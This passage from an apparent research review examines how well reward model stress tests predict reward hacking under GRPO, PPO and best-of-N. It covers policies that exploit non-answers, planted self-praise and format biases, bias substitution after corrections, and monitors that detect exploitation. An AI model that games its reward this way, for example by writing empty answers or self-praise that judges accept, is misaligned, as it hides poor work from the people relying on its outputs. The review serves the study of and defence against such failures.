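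The designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting PPO. One design with an $r^2$ of almost 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83. The researchers relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and advise against designing benchmarks only to match $\gamma$. This advice is sensible because $\gamma$ depends on the method of optimization. However, with only nine or ten policies whose scores differ so little, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for Goodhart's law.

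They also tried varied responses in code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In code, their design predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, but $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench's safety scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results, so reward models that scored higher on it tended to pick worse responses.

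### Process reward models under GRPO

*Reward Under Attack* stress-tests reward models and then uses them in policy-gradient training. Its stress test, PRM-BiasBench, has eight kinds of edit, four of them harmful. The test covers two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. The harmless edits barely changed their scores. Rewording, for example, changed the average score by −0.02 for Skywork's model and −0.01 for Qwen's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

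The harmful edits gave mixed results. Changing the numbers in the question while keeping the old solution lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen's model and 0.45 for Skywork's. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen's and 0.15 for Skywork's. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the paper's text describes Skywork's model as reliably penalizing the mismatch and Qwen's as mostly missing it, but its summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen's (0.32) than for Skywork's (0.20). Because of this contradiction, the result can't support a ranking of the two models.

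The researchers then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. With a Skywork model as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and this response contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

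To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Rewording lowered the score by 0.17 points on the policy's own solutions, compared with 0.02 in the stress test. Training may well have found phrasings that the fixed test set did not contain, but the two measurements also come from different reward models. The stress test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A separate attack, which searched for short strings of text that raise the score of flawed solutions, worked much better on the smaller model, so that model may have been more sensitive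 to wording from the start. Running the stress test on the smaller model would have settled the question.

The 43% figure also needs careful interpretation, because optimization partly selects for solutions whose exact wording happens to score well, so almost any rewrite would lower the average score. And the other 57% of the gain was not an improvement in reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

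The low accuracy is partly due to the policy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rarely solves an AIME problem, and GRPO can reinforce correct solutions only if the policy sometimes writes them, so even a perfect reward model might have achieved little. A comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly would have shown how much improvement was possible, but the experiment did not include one.

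Two reward models are too few to calculate a correlation, but the comparison between them goes against the stress test. Qwen's model reacted more strongly to wrong numbers and false assumptions, yet it failed faster and more completely in training. However, the same model gave the best PPO result of the ten that Kim and colleagues tried with the Mistral policy, so no single test score for it could have predicted both outcomes. Kim and colleagues combined its step scores with a geometric mean, used a KL penalty and trained a policy that could already solve many of the problems. *Reward Under Attack* used the lowest step score and trained a much weaker policy on harder problems.

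### Accuracy and probes as direct rivals

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which used a stress test score and accuracy as competing predictors for the same training runs. Its reward models are judges that compare a policy's final answer with a reference answer and return correct or incorrect. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. The researchers chose 14 kinds of non-answer and measured how often each judge accepted each kind. This is a sensitivity test, because an ideal judge would reject all of them.

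They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against four judges, in 24 runs, and recorded which non-answers it learned to exploit. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen exploited non-answer above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 0.379 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern before training | 0.847 |
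| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 0.937 |
| Product of the last two | 0.974 |

The stress test predicts exploitation much better than accuracy does, but the comparison is partly unfair. Each judge has one accuracy figure for all 14 patterns, so accuracy can't predict which of them a policy will exploit. It can only help predict which judges are vulnerable, and there were only four. Accuracy's score below 0.5 means exploitation was somewhat more common with the more accurate judges.

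A fairer comparison is between two of the judges, a small reasoning model and the same model after fine-tuning to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The stress test correctly ranked the fine-tuned judge as more exploitable, since that judge accepted two of the non-answers on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Policies never exploited a third judge, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

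Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had seen the same reversal with a larger policy. Their policy reached 57.3% on maths benchmarks when they trained it with the original model as a back-up to a rule-based checker. With the more accurate fine-tuned version, the best result was 55.6%, little better than the 55.0% from the rules alone. But their stress tests also raised a false alarm, because the original model accepted many non-answers in the tests, yet the policy never exploited it in training.

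Lyu and colleagues explain this by noting that a policy can't exploit a non-answer it never writes. Their best predictor, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded non-answers per training step. In a step with 256 responses, a pattern that makes up 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. A pattern that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The stress test alone would rank the second pattern higher, although the first collects rewards faster. In each of 12 runs where exploitation occurred, including some with judges held back for testing, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

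The policy almost never wrote these non-answers by itself, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Without this step, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. In six further runs, they added only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure again predicted which one the policy would exploit first. The results are strong evidence about which known fault a policy will exploit first, but weaker evidence about unlisted faults or about reward models that score open-ended writing, where no reference answer exists.

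Accuracy sometimes correctly predicts which reward model policies will exploit less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models that set the reward by checking responses against a list of criteria. The weak checker agreed with a panel of stronger models 76 to 82% of the time, and the other agreed 92% of the time. Policies exploited the more accurate checker less, though they still exploited it throughout training. The checkers' accuracy differed by at least 10 points, more than twice the gap between the two judges for which accuracy gave the wrong order.

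## Why training can exploit what a stress test missed

A fixed stress test can show that a reward model favours a feature, but whether training exploits that feature also depends on the policy. For training to exploit it, the policy must sometimes produce the feature, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The extra reward must also exceed any loss the feature causes, such as a lower score for content or a larger KL penalty. Finally, there must be no easier way to raise the reward, since the policy would learn that first.

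The first condition depends partly on how long training lasts. If a run samples 100,000 responses and the policy writes a phrase once in a million responses, there is a 90% chance that the phrase never appears. In that case, the reward model could give the phrase an enormous bonus without affecting training. Lyu and colleagues ran into this problem. Their policy exploited non-answers only after they had added some to its fine-tuning data.

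### Eight planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a reward and watched which ones a policy exploited. Their set-up, called CHERRL, uses rubric-based training, in which a language model acts as the judge and scores each response against a written list of criteria. They added a bonus to the judge's score:

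$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) = r_{\text{clean}}(x,y) + \alpha\, b(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score, from 0 to 1, and $b(y)$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 if not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The clean score stands in for true reward. In a check on 24 sampled training steps, the clean score differed from human scores by 0.095 on average.

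Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. On each dataset, they added one of four biases to the reward at a time. The lexical bias rewarded certain wording ("empower" on VerInstruct, a closing such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench). The other three rewarded a rigid three-part format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise, such as a final note that the response meets every requirement.

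Wang and colleagues define the start of exploitation as the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature each pass a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and report the most common result.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
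| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |

A stress test would have found all eight biases, because adding the feature to a response raises its score by 0.5 in every setting, apart from any effect on the clean score. Yet the policy exploited only six of the biases, and it began doing so between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. The bonus was always the same size, so its size can't explain any of these differences.

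The self-praise bias took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 on instruction following and from 42.8 to 47.4 on health. With the self-praise bias, both scores ended well below where they had started. A developer who checked either of the self-praise runs at step 400 would have seen little sign of the problem.

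### Why the onsets differed

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not exploit two biases because the features are rare in those settings. Instruction-following tasks seldom call for a warm closing, and answers to health questions seldom have a rigid three-part format, so the policy would need much longer to come across them. Wang and colleagues did not extend the runs to test this hypothesis. Inability doesn't explain the result for tone, since Qwen3-4B produced the warm closing in 98.7% of 300 trials when asked to.

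For the six exploited biases, they relate the onset to whether the feature tends to occur in good responses. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) with the odds in unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 steps. For example, if 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is

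$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.17/0.83} \approx 0.54.$$

Within each dataset, a lower ratio was associated with a later onset. Training for quality makes a feature more common if it appears mostly in good responses, but less common if it appears mostly in bad ones, in which case the bonus takes longer to outweigh that effect.

The pattern is based on six runs, and the two late self-praise runs account for much of it. The odds ratio is also noisy. For the format bias on VerInstruct, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. And it doesn't measure how common the feature is at the start, which should matter a lot. Under the approximation in the section on sycophancy, a feature's share of responses, $p$, initially grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a feature in 10% of responses spreads about nine times as fast as one in 1% with the same reward gap. An analysis with both the starting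 frequency and the odds ratio would show which predicts the onset better.

The format bias also spread slowly after its onset. In the other five runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. In the format run, it took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked for the format directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of writing a feature limits how fast a policy can exploit it.

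### Bonus size and competing gains

To test the effect of the bonus, Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger values of $\alpha$.

| Bonus | Onset, lexical bias on HealthBench | Onset, format bias on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 262 |

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both cases, but not in proportion. More than tripling the bonus made the format onset only 17% earlier. Even the smallest bonus equaled 30% of the full range of the clean score, so these runs don't show how small a bias must be for a policy not to exploit it. That limit could be very low with GRPO, which magnifies slight biases when responses are otherwise about equally good.

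CHERRL plants one bias at a time, so it doesn't test the third condition, that no easier gain is available. The best evidence for this condition comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose policies first exploited the non-answer that earned rewards most often. GRPO and RLOO compute advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt. Once all of those responses contain a rewarded feature, they receive the same bonus and it cancels out. The remaining score differences come from other features, including biases that mattered little before. This suggests that a fault that seems harmless early in training can later become the policy's best remaining source of reward.

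A developer who corrects the first bias by hand may have the same effect on the others.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study corrections that target a single bias, such as subtracting points for length. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained against the original reward model and $\pi'$ the policy trained against the corrected one, both from the same starting policy. Let $\phi_j$ measure some other feature that shouldn't affect the reward, such as how confident a response sounds. Two quantities then describe what the correction did:

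$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}].$$

The first is the change in the other feature and the second is the change in true reward. Together they define the possible outcomes:

| True reward | Other features stay the same | Another feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
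| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the policy improves overall but also starts to rely on another bias. A developer who measures only true reward will see a gain and can easily mistake this outcome for a full success.

### One test result, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test can always tell these outcomes apart. They show that one can choose a reward model, a correction, a true reward and a test set such that four starting policies lead respectively to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, while every test result is the same in all four cases.

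In symbols, let $T^{(k)}$ be the joint distribution, over the test set, of the original score, the corrected score, the true reward and all the features when the starting policy is $\pi_0^{(k)}$. The theorem gives four starting policies for which

$$T^{(1)}=T^{(2)}=T^{(3)}=T^{(4)}, \quad\text{so}\quad B(T^{(1)})=B(T^{(2)})=B(T^{(3)})=B(T^{(4)})$$

for every measure $B$ that uses only the test set. Preference accuracy is one such measure, and so are the accuracy drop and effect size on a fixed set of edited pairs. The result holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

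The underlying reason is that the test set doesn't depend on the starting policy, whereas the outcome of training does. A simple model from the paper's appendix makes this concrete. Suppose the features of the starting policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution, and the reward model's score is

$$r = a\cdot\text{length} + b\cdot\text{confidence} + \text{quality},$$

where only quality is true reward. The correction removes the length term. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the changes are

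$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{length},\text{confidence}), \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{length},\text{quality}).$$

Both depend on how length varies with the other features in the starting policy's own responses. With $a=\beta$ and invented covariances, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
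|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer responses contain more hedging and are also better. Removing the reward for length makes the policy write shorter responses, which are more confident and worse.

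The theorem proves only that such cases exist, so fixed tests may still be informative. The starting policies that developers use may resemble each other closely. If longer responses were better for nearly all of them, the same correction would nearly always have the same effect on true reward, and a fixed test could predict it well. Only experiments can show how often test results and training outcomes disagree. In Kim and colleagues' maths experiments, a well-built fixed test explained most of the variation in best-of-N results, but Malik and colleagues found that good test scores did not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

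Tests based on rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores, which can affect training even if the starting policy never changes. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings or the accuracy computed from them. But maximizing $2r-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same as maximizing $r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Correcting a bias usually changes the scale too, so a developer may mistake the effect of a weaker or stronger KL penalty for an effect of the correction.

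### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using one of Skywork's second-generation reward models, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They ran four seeds for each of three penalties ($\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8). The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

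| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who monitored only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. In the runs without a penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the decline.

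Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful substitution. Hedging takes up words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and the policy sounds more certain. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy and may not have caused it. The penalty could also have hurt accuracy directly, for instance by discouraging text that helps the model work out an answer. Both cases count as substitution under the taxonomy, which requires only that another feature changes and true reward doesn't rise. A run that penalized stated confidence as well as length would have helped separate the two explanations.

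The researchers also chose the penalties in advance instead of matching them to the reward model's actual length bias. Skywork's second-generation models are among the least biased towards length, so there may have been little bias to correct. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a policy overconfident and less accurate. A penalty that removed only the measured bias might have done less harm.

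A length penalty could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement. Yet in the GRPO runs, the policy became no more likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion, so correcting one feature doesn't necessarily shift another that correlates with it.

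### Published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of average score against length and subtracts it. On chat prompts from AlpacaEval, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value, which looks like near-complete success.

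That figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five reward models ended up favouring longer responses. Pooling can hide such effects. For example, a reward model may tend to favour shorter responses to any given prompt, but if the prompts with longer responses also get higher scores, the two tendencies can cancel out. Best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so only the preference within each prompt affects the result.

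After the correction, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. For one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. But part of this failure comes from the choice of measure, not the use of a fixed test. A fixed set with several responses per prompt would have revealed the new preference for short responses without any optimization.

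The other correction was the linear edit by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*. It kept true reward above its original level for four of the five reward models and lowered it for the fifth.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. For five of them, there is evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five that evidence comes from the re-test. Another 12 measured the trained policy and found a gain in true reward but didn't report changes in a stated set of other features, so they can't rule out a contaminated success. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 reported everything needed to establish a full success, and none measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to change. Developers therefore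 can't tell from the published evidence whether the corrections introduced new biases, although the survey doesn't show that the corrections failed.

### Testing on the policy's own outputs

The remedy in the paper's second theorem is to measure the true reward and the other features on the outputs of both trained policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, which is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the values of $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$, which are averages over those outputs. The theorem therefore specifies what developers should measure after optimizing a policy, but it doesn't provide a way to predict the result of training.

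Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a checklist for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Optimize a policy against the corrected reward model, using best-of-N sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, and report the change in true reward.
- Report changes in features other than the target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the scale of the scores before and after the correction.
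- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different lineages, and estimate the bias from differences between responses to the same prompt.

Like the list of edits in a stress test, the checklist is limited because someone has to choose the features. The authors accept that passing it rules out substitution only among the features the developer measured. The checklist also requires a measure of true reward on new outputs. This is easy to get in maths, but open-ended writing requires human votes or a judge model, which has its own biases.

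*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses controlled edits to test whether high scores reflect content. Its Evaluator Stress Test checks that each edit preserves the response's meaning. If a score collapses after a change of format, for example, the high score probably came from the format. *Reward Under Attack* applied the same idea by rewording a trained policy's solutions.

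The researchers compared the test's verdicts with human labels for 1,200 language model outputs, covering four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. Precision was 74.2%, so about three in four flagged outputs were real cases of exploitation. Recall was 78.6%, so the test missed about one in five real cases. Warning signs appeared before quality declined, and when the researchers used the test to make corrections during training, the policy's win rate with human judges rose by 8.3 points.

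Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If half of the labelled outputs were exploitation, the reported figures would imply that the test also flags 27% of honest outputs. Early in training, when perhaps 5% of outputs exploit the judge, the test would flag about 30% of all outputs, and only 13% of those flags would be correct. A rise in the share of flagged outputs is therefore a better early warning than any single flag.

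Akter and colleagues also report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments. But an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives identical figures for a set of six anomaly detectors. Those detectors check for signs such as a falling correlation between proxy and true reward, and none of them edits an input. These figures are therefore poor evidence for stress tests, and the language model results are the relevant ones.

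A monitor can also look for exploitation without a list of features to check. Wang and colleagues gave a language model agent the logs from CHERRL's six exploited runs. The logs included the prompts, responses, total scores and grading criteria, but not the planted bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, proposed a pattern and traced when it had become common. The best version of the agent placed the onset of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the slow format run. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The comparison left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

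### Searching for failures and retraining on them

Developers can also search for a reward model's faults before training a policy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy trained to write responses that people prefer. At each step of writing, the policy proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token $v$ that minimizes

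$$r(x,\,y_{<i},\,v) - \eta \log \pi(v \mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term pushes the score down, and the second, with weight $\eta$, keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign between the terms, which would favour unlikely tokens, contrary to the stated purpose.) To find bad responses that score too high, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences and pick the tokens that push the score up.

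The search covers the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found especially influential. A variant counts as a failure if it reverses the pair's ranking, as when a new version of the preferred response scores below the original rejected one. Pathmanathan and Huang add the failures to the training data with the correct labels and train a new reward model from scratch.

They tested the retrained models on two safety datasets with four kinds of edit: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. In the paper's later version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) put the average improvement in robustness at 35 to 45%. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512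 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so any real loss of accuracy is small.

REFORM's search was most clearly better than the alternatives at finding good responses that score too low. Random edits and edits by a prompted large language model seldom found these, but they were about as successful as REFORM at finding bad responses that score too high. A policy exploits high scores for bad responses. Low scores for good responses can hold training back, but they don't draw the policy towards bad behaviour.

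Gemini, the judge, also rated responses slightly less harmful when the retrained reward model was used for best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether REFORM delays or prevents the decline that comes with long optimization. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim the method finds every failure, and they note that it produces examples of failures without explaining them.

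### What each approach costs

The table compares the work involved when a developer wants to compare an original reward model with a corrected one. The sizes are invented but typical.

| Approach | Responses to generate | Scores to compute | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stress test, 1,000 pairs before and after editing | None | 8,000 | Writing and checking the edits, once |
| Best-of-16 on 500 prompts, two starting policies | 16,000 | 32,000 | True reward of up to 2,000 selected responses |
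| REFORM on 5% of 42,537 pairs | About 4,250 | About 8.5 million, on partial responses | Training a new reward model |
| GRPO, two starting policies, four seeds | 16 training runs | Included in training | True reward of the trained policies' outputs |

The REFORM figure assumes ten candidate tokens per step and 200-token responses. The paper presents the method as efficient because it adds only 10% to the training data, while a rival method, RRM, multiplies the data by eight. But RRM's extra pairs reuse existing responses to other prompts and need no search, so training set size alone doesn't show which method takes less compute.

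Policy-gradient training takes far more compute. CHERRL's experiments used about 2,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for at least 14 runs, or up to about 140 hours per run, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 27-billion-parameter judges. At that rate, the 16 runs in the table would take roughly 2,300 hours. Monitoring a run with the log-reading agent cost only about five cents more.

A developer can reuse a fixed test for every new reward model, whatever the policy. Tests on a policy's outputs lose relevance when the policy changes, although many reward models can score the same best-of-N samples.

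Best-of-N also reveals some biases long before policy-gradient training would. Suppose the starting policy includes self-praise in 1% of its responses. At least one of 16 samples will then contain it for 15% of prompts, and with a bonus as large as CHERRL's, that sample will usually win. The increase would be easy to see. If the policy includes self-praise in only one response in 10,000, it would appear among the 16 samples for about one prompt in 600. A test with 500 prompts would then have a 45% chance of missing it altogether, but the policy could still find it during a long training run.
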